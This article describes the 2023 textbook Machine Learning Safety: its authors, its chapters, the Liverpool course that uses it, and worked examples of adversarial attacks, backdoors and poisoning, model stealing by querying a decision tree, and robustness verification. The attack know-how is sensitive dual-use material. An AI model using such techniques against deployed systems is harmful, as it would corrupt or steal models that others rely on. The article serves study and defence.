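# Machine Learning Safety (2023), the textbook by Huang, Jin and Ruan

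## The book, its authors and the course it serves

*Machine Learning Safety* (2023), by Xiaowei Huang, Gaojie Jin and Wenjie Ruan, is a university textbook about how machine learning models fail and what engineers can do about it. In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training produces a model, which is a function that usually takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label such as "stop sign". The book's subject is narrower than "AI safety" as the phrase is used in debates about machines that escape human control. Huang and his co-authors treat safety as a set of properties that a model has or lacks, such as returning the same label when a little noise is added to the photograph.

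The book has 321 pages and 17 chapters. Springer's description cites medical diagnosis and fully autonomous vehicles as uses that make the subject pressing. It lists three groups of techniques: attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, formal verification that aims to prove their absence, and adversarial training, which prepares a model for attack during training. Springer dates the electronic edition to 28 April 2023 and the hardcover to the next day. Huang's news list at the University of Liverpool dates publication to December 2022, and his slides cite the book under both 2022 and 2023.

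### The authors and their research

Huang is a professor of computer science at Liverpool and previously worked at Oxford and the University of New South Wales. Before turning to neural networks, he worked in logic, on formal languages for stating what several agents know and can achieve, and on model checking, a family of algorithms that test whether a system satisfies such a statement in all its possible behaviours. In 2017 his group published DLV, one of the first programs to attempt the same kind of check on deep neural networks. The book also follows this approach of stating a property exactly, then proving it or finding a counterexample.

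Much of the group's work has concerned vehicles. Its SOLITUDE project, with the British defence laboratory Dstl, built safety arguments for an autonomous underwater vehicle, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning* (2022) reports case studies on simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. In slides for a talk at the University of Liverpool, Huang presented this research alongside DO-178B/C, the standard for airborne software, and ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Manufacturers in those industries must produce evidence that a product is safe before it enters service. Huang's laboratory wants the same for machine learning, and writes in its mission statement that every AI system in a safety-critical setting "should come with a certification guarantee".

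Jin, also at Liverpool when the book appeared, worked with Huang on training neural networks. He led a 2020 paper on how correlation among a network's weights affects its performance on new data, and a 2022 paper that used statistics of the weights to improve adversarial training. Ruan was a senior lecturer at the University of Exeter, where he directed the Trustworthy AI Lab. His doctoral research at Adelaide was on locating elderly people and recognising their activities without a wearable device, to help them live independently. In 2018 he, Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska published a method for computing the range of outputs a network can produce.

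All this research appears in the textbook. In one exercise, students apply the 2018 method by hand, and Huang is an author of eight of the seventeen works in the testing chapter's bibliography. Students therefore learn the subject from people who built some of its tools, and those people chose which parts of it to cover.

### The machine learning a reader needs

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It usually computes a number from the input and turns that number into a label. Training adjusts the constants in that computation, called weights, to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the training examples.

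One of the book's exercises shows how much hangs on the choice of loss. It gives two functions of three measurements:

$$f_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 20x_3 - 330, \qquad f_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + 23x_3 - 332$$

The first of four samples is (182, 87, 11.3), with a target of 325. For this sample, $f_1$ predicts 347, which is 22 too high, and $f_2$ predicts −64.1, which is 389.1 too low. The mean squared error over the four samples is about 1,700 for $f_1$ and 151,000 for $f_2$, so $f_1$ predicts the targets far better. The exercise then replaces the targets with the labels 0, 1, 1, 0 and counts a positive output as a prediction of 1. Under this rule, $f_1$ predicts 1 for every sample and $f_2$ predicts 0 for every sample, so they make the same number of errors, two each.

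Logistic regression, a standard method for two-label problems, converts each result into a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily. $f_2$ has the lower loss under this method, about 28 against 182, because its wrong answers are less extreme. (The printed solution wrongly adds 1.1 to the loss of $f_2$ for a sample where the penalty is practically zero, but the error doesn't change the ranking.) The comparison between the same two functions comes out differently under each of the three losses. Training reduces only the loss that the designer picked, so it doesn't directly protect a property that the loss leaves out, such as stability under noise.

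Most training methods reduce a loss by using its gradient, the list of slopes that give the change in loss for a small change in each weight. For example, a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, might be trained on one example, $x = 2$ with target 6. At $w = 1$, the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to $w$ is −16, so increasing $w$ slightly reduces the error. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from $w$ raises it to 2.6 and reduces the error to 0.64. An attacker can instead use the slope with respect to $x$ to find which change in the input increases the error. With $w$ held at 2.6, lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.9 raises the error from 0.64 to 1.12. Attacks on image classifiers often change thousands of pixels at once in this way.

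A neural network stacks simple computations in layers. A common kind of layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone:

$$h = \max(0, Wx + b)$$

The chapter on deep learning explains why a perceptron, a single weighted sum with a threshold, is too weak, and its exercises use the XOR problem to show this. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and outputs 1 if the result is positive. Correct outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) require $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ to be positive, and (0,0) requires $b$ to be zero or less. Together these make $w_1 + w_2 + b$ positive, which gives the wrong output for (1,1). Two ReLU units can solve the problem using only the weights 1 and −1, by computing $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$.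 Since each ReLU unit outputs either zero or its sum unchanged, a ReLU network of any size is piecewise linear, and verification methods exploit that.

The remaining idea is reinforcement learning, which uses no labelled examples. An agent, such as a robot's controller, observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives a high total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so it can have the same weaknesses as other neural networks, and one bad action can affect every state that follows.

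### The seventeen chapters

The chapters fall into four parts: Safety Properties, Safety Threats, Safety Solutions and Extended Safety Solutions. Chapter 2, *Model Evaluation Methods*, covers the ordinary statistics developers use to compare models, all of which depend on data collected before development starts. Chapter 3, *Safety and Security Properties*, starts from that dependence. In it, Huang and colleagues argue that risks can enter at any stage of a model's life, and that researchers have found many of them in models with excellent test scores. The properties range from robustness to the privacy of the training data. Chapter 4 is titled *Practice*.

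The chapters on individual algorithms come next and share a pattern, which chapter 5, *Decision Tree*, illustrates. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of questions about it. The training algorithm picks each question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, a quantity called information gain. In the book's small data set on whether to play tennis, humidity has a gain of 0.15, wind 0.05 and temperature 0.03, so humidity is the best question of the three. After training the tree, the authors present algorithms that find safety and security risks in the tree or its training. They draw on research into evading tree ensembles with crafted inputs, copying a model by querying its public interface, and embedding a chosen piece of knowledge in a tree ensemble.

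Chapter 7 covers linear and logistic regression, and chapter 8 covers naive Bayes, a classifier built on simple probability counts. Chapter 10, on deep learning, starts with the perceptron and moves on to convolutional networks, which extract features from an image layer by layer, and backpropagation, which computes the gradient. The second half of the chapter catalogues vulnerabilities, including adversarial attacks, poisoned training data and model theft.

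Chapter 11 covers proofs of robustness, with methods including integer programming and reachability analysis. Chapter 12 presents one technique each for improving robustness, generalisation (performance on new data) and privacy. Chapter 13 covers robots controlled by deep reinforcement learning. The authors reuse verification tools made for image networks and address the "sim-to-real" problem, that a policy trained in a simulator may fail on a physical machine. Chapter 14 covers software testing adapted to neural networks, for models too large to verify. Testing is less conclusive than proof, but the aviation and car industries already know how to audit it. Appendices cover mathematical foundations and a competition.

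A library catalogue may show a different table of contents from the one in the published book. The record at Hacettepe University in Turkey has the right page count and series but lists six chapters, with titles such as "Safety of Simple Machine Learning Models" and "Probabilistic Graph Model". The list is probably an early outline that Springer sent to catalogues and never replaced. It sorts the material mainly by type of model, from simple to deep, whereas the parts of the published book go from properties to threats to solutions.

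### Teaching from it

The book is the set text for COMP219 (Advanced Artificial Intelligence), a second-year undergraduate module at the University of Liverpool. In 2022/23 the module had 26 to 30 lectures, two assignments together worth 30% of the mark, and a final exam worth 70%. According to the module page for that year, the textbook "will be published soon". A public GitHub repository holds code for the chapters and a draft of the book.

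The module's stated aims and learning outcomes describe a general course and do not mention safety. Students should be able to explain how an agent perceives, infers and acts, choose and apply suitable learning algorithms, build and train deep networks, and develop reinforcement learning for suitable applications. However, Huang's page, which still listed the module in 2026, links to its materials as "AI Safety Lecture Notes". The safety content seems to come from the book and the lecturer, so a successor using another textbook could drop it without changing the official description.

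Most courses, if they cover attacks at all, leave them to a later, optional module. Students benefit from learning about attacks alongside each algorithm. A second-year student who has just seen someone fool a decision tree is unlikely to conclude that only neural networks are fragile, or that a high test score proves a model is fit for use. The student also needs the algorithm fresh in mind to follow the attack, since attacks on simple models often exploit how the model is built.

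The arrangement also has drawbacks. Chapter 3 defines the properties before the reader has trained any of the models in the later chapters. Most of the attacks in chapter 10 ignore the network's internal structure, so many of them also work on simpler models. Earlier chapters often refer forward to chapter 10, so a student reading in order has to jump ahead. The book's 321 pages allow only about 19 for each of its 17 chapters to cover an algorithm, its weaknesses and sometimes exercises. A student who wants to understand the algorithms properly will probably need one of the three other books recommended on the module page, which include Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* and *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville.

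The exercises vary in how much preparation they require. Some involve finding the critical points of a function or writing a short program that attacks logistic regression, which a student with first-year calculus and some Python can manage. In others, students must prove that a small network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how fast its output can change as its input changes. One exercise is closer to a research question than to second-year homework, because students must decide which assumptions about the distribution of random weights are reasonable in PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of statistics that bounds a model's error on new data.

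Parts of the material have aged. The deep learning chapter focuses on convolutional networks. Its bibliography stops at 2021 and has no paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A student who wants to attack or defend a chatbot will have to adapt the ideas without the book's help. Huang's own research has moved to guardrails for language models and the safety of AI agents, and he now describes exact verification as a gold standard that does not scale to production networks. The older examples are still useful for teaching, since a student can check a two-unit network on paper.

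### Reception

Subhankar Ray reviewed the book in *Computing Reviews* on 29 March 2024. Springer's publicity quotes two sentences from the review, with a cut between them. Ray calls Huang, Jin and Ruan top researchers in the field and writes that the book "leaves a reader longing for more profound insights". Springer presumably chose that line as praise for a book that makes readers want to learn more. It can be read at least as easily as a complaint that the treatment is thin, which would be understandable given how many topics the book covers in so few pages.

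Huang reports more than 61,000 accesses as of April 2026, or roughly 1,700 a month over the three years since Springer's publication date. For a specialised textbook, that suggests steady use well beyond one module in Liverpool. But accesses are not readers. One student who opens ten chapters may add ten to the total, and a glance at a page may count as much as working through the exercises. Libraries also get the book in Springer's electronic collections, as the Max Planck Society's catalogue shows, so many people can open a chapter without anyone having chosen to buy the book. The number of other universities that teach from it would be better evidence of its influence.

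## What the book means by safety

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of held-back test examples that it labels correctly. Chapter 3 of the textbook starts with what accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a hospital trains a model to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear", and the model labels 97% of the test images correctly. If someone tampered with the training data so that a small mark in the corner always produces "clear", the hospital can't detect this from the score, because no test image carries the mark. The score also doesn't measure whether a stranger can use the model to find out which patients' X-rays the hospital trained it on.

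### Eight properties and threats

*Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022) lists eight properties that a certificate for a model might cover, and ends the list with "etc". Huang's later slides in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety* cite the textbook for the same eight and call them "known threats". The table applies them to the hospital's model.

| Property or threat | What it means for the X-ray model | Stage |
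|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model does well on new X-rays of the kind it trained on | Depends on data and training, shows in use |
| Uncertainty | The model gives a warning when its answer is likely to be wrong | Use |
| Robustness | Small changes to an X-ray leave the answer alone | Use |
| Data poisoning | An attacker tampers with the training X-rays to corrupt the model | Data collection and training |
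| Backdoor | A secret mark, the trigger, makes the model give the attacker's answer | Planted in training, set off in use |
| Model stealing | An outsider builds a copy by sending queries | Use |
| Membership inference | An outsider learns whether a given X-ray was in the training data | Use |
| Model inversion | An outsider reconstructs a training X-ray | Use |

The list mixes three qualities that a developer wants with five things that an attacker might do. It also stretches the word "safety", since model stealing mainly hurts the owner's business. Stealing a model can still affect safety indirectly, because a thief can search the copy for weaknesses in private and then try them on the original. *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation* (Bensalem, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds interpretability and fairness to the eight.

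Generalisation and robustness are easy to confuse because both concern inputs the model has not seen. A lecture at the University of Pisa distinguishes generalisation, which is performance on unseen but similar data, from robustness, which is performance under small local perturbations. Generalisation is measured as average performance on random inputs, so a thousand new X-rays give a fair estimate of it. Robustness depends on the worst input near a given one, which a random sample will almost never contain. A model with 97% accuracy could therefore fail on a slightly altered version of every X-ray it got right. *Safety and reliability of deep learning* (Huang, 2021) treats generalisation and robustness as the major risks.

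Data poisoning is a method, and a backdoor is one possible result. Northeastern University teaches backdoor poisoning as one of several kinds of poisoning, some of which make the whole model worse. Mislabeling thousands of X-rays, for example, poisons the data without creating a backdoor, and the developer will probably notice the drop in accuracy. An attacker who can edit the finished model's weights might also plant a backdoor without touching the data. The bibliography of chapter 3 includes a method for "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

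Membership inference and model inversion both leak training data through repeated queries, as University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2026) explains. An attacker who already has a patient's X-ray uses membership inference to check whether the model was trained on it, while an attacker without the X-ray uses model inversion to try to recreate it. Model stealing targets the model itself, and a thief might take an approximation of its behaviour, its architecture, its weights or the settings used to train it (University of Waterloo, 2025).

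### Robustness and the smallest attack

Ruan, Yi and Huang (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning*, call adversarial robustness "a very specific notion of robustness". ISO (2023) uses the word more broadly, for a system's ability to maintain its performance under varying conditions, which would include fog or a worn camera. The narrow notion has the advantage of an exact definition. In the notation of Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, an input is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the model computes a score $f_l(x)$ for each label $l$ and returns the label with the highest score. Write $f(x)$ for that label. The model is robust at $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ if

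$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every valid } x'$$

The subscript ∞ means that distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. A subscript 2 would mean Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If $f(x)$ is correct but $f$ gives a nearby $x'$ a different label that a person would not give it, $x'$ is an adversarial example. A University of Pennsylvania lecture marks such a point as a "bug".

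To find one, an attacker can solve an optimisation problem. Huang gives one of the earliest versions, the L-BFGS attack, which takes its name from a standard numerical routine:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_l f_l(x+r) = t, \qquad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation and $t$ is a wrong label that the attacker picks. The first constraint forces the mistake; without it, the best solution would be to change nothing. The second keeps the result a valid image by ruling out pixel values that no camera can produce, such as a brightness of −3.

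The slides describe minimising the length of $r$ as the part of the problem that keeps the human decision unchanged. No one has a formula for what a person would answer, so the problem uses the length of $r$ instead, on the assumption that people give two nearly identical images the same label. Without some limit on $r$, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and report that the model now answers "dog". But the minimum length may not be small. If even the shortest successful $r$ visibly changes the picture, the attacker has solved the minimisation problem without finding an adversarial example.

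The solution also measures robustness. If the shortest $r$ over all wrong labels has length 0.3, the model keeps its label under every valid change shorter than 0.3. On a large network, however, an attack program usually finds some successful $r$ without showing that it is the shortest, and a failed search doesn't prove that no successful $r$ exists. Later chapters therefore cover proofs of robustness.

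### A linear example

For a linear classifier, anyone can solve the problem by hand. Take weights $w = (3, -4)$, a constant $b = 0.5$ and the input $x = (0.6, 0.5)$, and let a positive score mean label A and a negative one label B. The score is

$$3(0.6) - 4(0.5) + 0.5 = 0.3$$

so the model answers A. The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights, at a rate of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ per unit of distance. The boundary therefore lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.3/5 = 0.06, at the point (0.564, 0.548), and any step beyond it gives B.

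If the attacker instead has a limit on the change to each number, it is best to change both by the full amount allowed. Lowering the first number by $\delta$ and raising the second by $\delta$ reduces the score by $3\delta + 4\delta$, so $\delta$ = 0.3/7, or about 0.043, is enough. Both inputs move by the same amount whatever the size of their weights, and the sign of each weight determines the direction.

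With two inputs, the two distances are similar. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 inputs, one per pixel. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the score is 1, the Euclidean length of the weights is 1, so the boundary is at Euclidean distance 1. But the sizes of the weights add up to 100, so changing each pixel by 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary, provided no pixel is too close to 0 or 1 to move that far. On a screen with 255 steps of brightness, that is between two and three steps, which few people would notice.

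Turning one pixel from black to white also covers a Euclidean distance of 1, but it moves the score by only 0.01. The attack works because 10,000 tiny changes all push the score the same way. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. So a model can pass every test with random noise and still fail against a crafted perturbation of the same size. High dimension makes an attack through tiny changes possible, but not inevitable. A model with a weight of 1 on one pixel and zero on the rest has the same Euclidean margin, yet an attacker would have to change that pixel completely.

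Attackers also exploit the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang presents next to the L-BFGS attack, fixes the limit $\epsilon$ and moves every pixel by that amount in the direction that raises the loss:

$$r = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. One step can miss if the network bends along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, pulls the result back inside the limit after each one and restarts from random points. Politecnico di Torino's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for evaluating robustness. It is also the basis of adversarial training.

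### The same questions for a decision tree

The attack formula doesn't require a neural network, so a student can already try it on the decision trees of chapter 5. Suppose a small tree decides whether to play tennis, with humidity and wind scaled from 0 to 1. It answers "play" if humidity is at most 0.70. Otherwise it answers "play" if wind is at most 0.30 and "stay in" if wind is higher. On a day with humidity 0.74 and wind 0.50, it answers "stay in". An attacker who wants "play" can lower humidity by 0.04 or wind by 0.20, so the nearest error is 0.04 away. *ART decision tree classifier attack*, a code notebook, uses a similar search on trained trees. It moves up from the current leaf and into a neighbouring branch, without computing a gradient. For a single tree, checking every leaf finds the nearest error exactly. A hundred voting trees with eight leaves each have up to $8^{100}$ combinations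 of leaves, which is too many to check.

An outsider can also steal the decision tree by querying it. With wind fixed at 0.50, the outsider varies only humidity, and each query halves the interval in which the answer changes. Ten queries locate the humidity threshold of 0.70 to within a thousandth. Researchers still publish subtler ways to copy trees. *BarkBeetle (2025)* does it by inducing hardware faults, and *TrEEStealer (2026)* by tracking the branches that a hidden tree takes.

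According to a footnote in the chapter, an embedded piece of "knowledge" takes the form of a condition that one feature lies in a narrow range around a chosen value. In the tennis tree, such a rule might be that wind between 0.499 and 0.501 always means "play". A couple of extra questions in the tree would implement it, and ordinary test days would rarely trigger it. The rule is useful knowledge if an expert supplies it, but a backdoor if an attacker does. Trees also illustrate the link between generalisation and privacy. *Decision Tree Learning* covers overfitting and when to stop growing a tree. A tree that grows until each leaf holds one training example will probably do worse on new data, and its narrow leaves may reveal which examples it was trained on.

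Finding the nearest error in a decision tree by hand is good preparation for the deep learning chapter, because attacks on neural networks try to approximate the same result. The University of Liverpool's short description of the module, unlike its stated aims, includes the vulnerabilities of machine learning as well as its performance. Trees can also introduce students to adversarial examples in images. A 2026 seminar at Washington State University demonstrated these with decision trees and tree ensembles trained on 60,000 handwritten digits.

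### Where the definition gives the wrong verdict

A model that answers "pneumonia" to every X-ray is robust at every input and for every $\epsilon$, because the definition requires only that the answer stay the same. Robustness therefore has to be measured alongside correctness. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, include correctness in their tests by comparing each new input with a nearby one that the model is known to classify correctly. This works only near inputs that someone has already labelled.

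A small change to an input sometimes ought to change the answer. For example, filling in ten black pixels can turn a thinly drawn 3 into an 8. The Euclidean size of this change is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and a model that still answers "3" is robust to this change but wrong. No model that uses at least two labels can be robust at every valid input, however small $\epsilon$ is. A path between two inputs with different labels can be divided into steps shorter than $\epsilon$, and the label must change at some step. Researchers therefore require robustness only around chosen inputs, usually from the test data. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that this gives no guarantee for inputs far from the known ones, which a network in use is very likely to receive.

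A small rotation can produce a large Euclidean distance without changing which digit people see. If a 1 drawn as a vertical line of 21 white pixels on a black grid is tilted by 6 degrees around its middle, 12 of the pixels move one column sideways, so 24 pixels switch between black and white. The Euclidean distance is about 4.9, more than it took to turn a 3 into an 8, but everyone still reads a 1. Any Euclidean limit that allows this rotation therefore also allows the change from 3 to 8. Limiting the largest change to any single pixel works even less well, because that change is 1 here, and a limit of 1 allows every possible image.

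Huang shows a handwritten 0 that a model reads as a 2 after a spatial distortion, and notes that such attacks need a different metric that measures how far pixels move. Another solution is to require the same label for every rotation up to a stated angle. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety (2021)* describes research that turned common image distortions into 12 such properties. A person still has to choose the range of distortions, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

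### The authors' formulas for robustness and backdoors

Bensalem and colleagues present a specification language, MLS², that can express all ten of their properties. A formula tells a program exactly what to check, although safety requirements rarely arrive as complete formal specifications, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models (2026)* points out. Huang gives this formula for robustness:

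$$\varphi_{rob}(w,x) \triangleq \Box\big(\text{inference} \Rightarrow \varphi^1_{rob}(w,x)\big)$$

$$\varphi^1_{rob}(w,x) \triangleq \forall r:\ \|r\|_2 \le c \;\Rightarrow\; \big|P(Y|x+r,w)(\hat y) - P(Y|x,w)(\hat y)\big| \le \epsilon_{rob}$$

The box means "at all times", and $P(Y|x,w)(\hat y)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to its predicted label $\hat y$ on input $x$. The formula means that whenever the model is in use, no perturbation of length $c$ or less changes the probability of the predicted label by more than $\epsilon_{rob}$.

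This requirement differs from requiring the label to stay the same. Suppose $\epsilon_{rob}$ is 0.1. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.53 to 0.46, the X-ray model meets the requirement even though its answer changes to "clear". A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 violates the requirement, but the answer is still "pneumonia". The formula guarantees that the label stays the same only when the original probability exceeds 0.5 by more than $\epsilon_{rob}$.

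The backdoor formula is about the training data. It first defines what it means for a data set $d$ to produce a resistant model:

$$\varphi^2_{bac}(d) \triangleq \neg\exists r\,\forall x\,\forall y:\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(W|d)}\big(P(Y|x+r,w)(y_{adv})\big) \ge \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(W|d)}\big(P(Y|x+r,w)(y)\big)$$

No single trigger $r$, added to every input, makes the attacker's label $y_{adv}$ at least as probable as every other label. Training involves chance, so the formula averages over the weights that training on $d$ might produce; that is the role of $\mathbb{E}$. The full property compares clean data with poisoned data:

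$$\varphi_{bac}(w, d_{train}, d_{adv}) \triangleq \neg\Diamond\big(\text{training} \wedge \varphi^2_{bac}(d_{train}) \wedge \neg\varphi^2_{bac}(d_{train} \cup d_{adv})\big)$$

The diamond means "at some time". There must never be a moment in training when the usual data would give a resistant model but the same data plus the attacker's examples $d_{adv}$ would not. The formula compares the two cases because some perturbations fool a model on many images even though nobody planted them. It counts a trigger as a backdoor only if the attacker's data created it.

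The formula as printed in the slides, though, sets no limit on the size of $r$. Suppose clean training yields the linear model from the earlier example, with weights (3, −4). Adding (−1, 1) to any valid input makes its score −3.5 or lower, so this "trigger" always produces label B. If B is the attacker's label, the clean model counts as not resistant, and no amount of poisoning can then count as a backdoor under the formula. A limit like the $c$ in the robustness formula would fix this. The formula is also strict in requiring the trigger to work "for every input", so one that works on 99 X-rays out of 100 does not count.

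## Proving robustness, training for it and estimating reliability

A formula for robustness defines what a model should do. An engineer who wants to use the hospital's X-ray model also needs evidence that the model does it. To get that evidence, the engineer can attack the model, prove properties of it or estimate how often it fails.

If projected gradient descent runs for an hour and finds no way to change the model's answer on an X-ray, a different attack or different settings might still find one. A proof can show that no change up to a stated size will alter the answer, but only for that one X-ray. An estimated failure rate, such as one error per thousand images, covers all the images the hospital expects to see. But it is an average, so the model may still always get some X-rays wrong, and the rate may no longer hold once the hospital sees different patients.

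*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute stated properties of networks. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, so a verifier that reports a proof of one of these false properties has a bug. Bugs are common enough to matter. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. A verifier's proof is much stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it depends on the verifier's code being correct. The organisers eventually want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

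### How a verifier works

Let $y$ be the margin by which the correct label beats its rival, so the model is right whenever $y$ is positive. To prove that $y$ stays positive over a region, a verifier can translate the network into linear constraints and search for an input in the region with $y \le 0$. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU units need work. Huang gives each unit an on/off variable $t$. If $z$ is the unit's weighted sum and $v$ its output, the constraints are

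$$v \ge z, \quad v \le z + Mt, \quad v \ge 0, \quad v \le M(1-t), \quad t \in \{0,1\}$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any value in the network. With $t = 0$, the first two constraints force $v = z$ and the third requires $z$ to be at least zero, so the unit is on. With $t = 1$, the last two force $v = 0$ and the first requires $z$ to be at most zero, so the unit is off. If a solver finds a solution with $y \le 0$, that solution is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

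Intervals offer a cheaper method. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 0.35$$

The first ReLU's output lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The second's input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so its output lies between 0 and 0.1. These ranges give a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.05 on the result, which is too low to prove robustness. The bound is loose because it combines the first ReLU's value at $x = 0.4$ with the second's value at $x = 0.6$, and no single input produces both.

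Splitting on the second ReLU solves this. If $x$ is at most 0.5, the unit is off and $y = x - 0.35$, which is at least 0.05. If $x$ is 0.5 or more, the unit is on, the two $x$ terms cancel and $y$ is exactly 0.15. In both cases $y$ is at least 0.05, so the property holds.

The first ReLU needs no split, since $x$ is always positive. But each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases and fifty give about $10^{15}$. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have 300 units each, so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by bounding $y$ in each case and splitting further only where the bound is still negative. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, checking a property took from seconds to days and some runs never finished, while the contest now allows 116 seconds.

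Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. Suppose the verifier lets $t$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve. With $M = 0.1$, the smallest value that works in the example, the constraints then imply $v \le (x - 0.4)/2$ for the second ReLU. This gives $y \ge x/2 - 0.15 \ge 0.05$, which proves the property without any split. With $M = 1$, the same method gives a lower bound of only −0.4. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on each unit with splitting, and runs both on graphics processors.

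Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska's 2018 method uses global optimisation instead. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change, which is 1 in the example. The network gives $y = 0.05$ at $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.15$ at $x = 0.6$. With a slope of at most 1, $y$ can't fall below 0 between these points, and it could reach 0 only at $x = 0.45$. The method therefore runs the network there and gets 0.10. With this value, $y$ can't fall below 0.05 anywhere in the interval, and it equals 0.05 at $x = 0.4$, so that is the exact minimum.

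This method runs the network without using its internal structure, so its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs. Ten trial values per input make $10^5$ combinations for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but $10^{784}$ for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. The method also needs a good constant, since with a limit of 2 instead of 1, the first bound in the example would be −0.10.

### How far exact verification scales

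The main objection to all this, which Huang himself makes, is that exact verification doesn't scale to production networks. His University of Liverpool page also describes it as NP-hard. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, whose method is part of the winning verifier, likewise describes formal verification as NP-complete and slow. One of the contest's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT, each with up to 100 true-or-false variables, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Finding a counterexample for one of these networks amounts to solving the corresponding puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing that.

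NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers do well on many practical problems. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so the sophisticated tools are valuable mainly for their proofs.

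However, the 94% is weak evidence about large networks. Nearly a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. These take 30 numbers that a language model computed from a sentence, and the proof doesn't cover the language model. Another 400 problems involve image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The winner left only 209 problems unsettled in total, so it must have settled at least 191 of these 400.

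The largest network in the contest, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it. Some of those are much easier than the network's size suggests, because the perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The contest's ViT benchmark, for image classifiers built as vision transformers, uses two networks, one with two layers and one with three, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The input regions can also be tiny, and one benchmark for indoor robots considers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Exact proofs therefore suit small controllers and classifiers, and are far out of reach for large language models, which have billions of parameters.

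### Guarantees from sampling

Huang's group has moved to statistical guarantees, which he calls "the practical sweet spot" on his page. These guarantees require only the model's outputs, so they work on much larger networks.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $p$, above one half, the label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

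$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to the original model, and a small chance of error remains because $p$ comes from a sample. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a distance of 0.32 allows a change to every value of about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps. More noise can extend the distance, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

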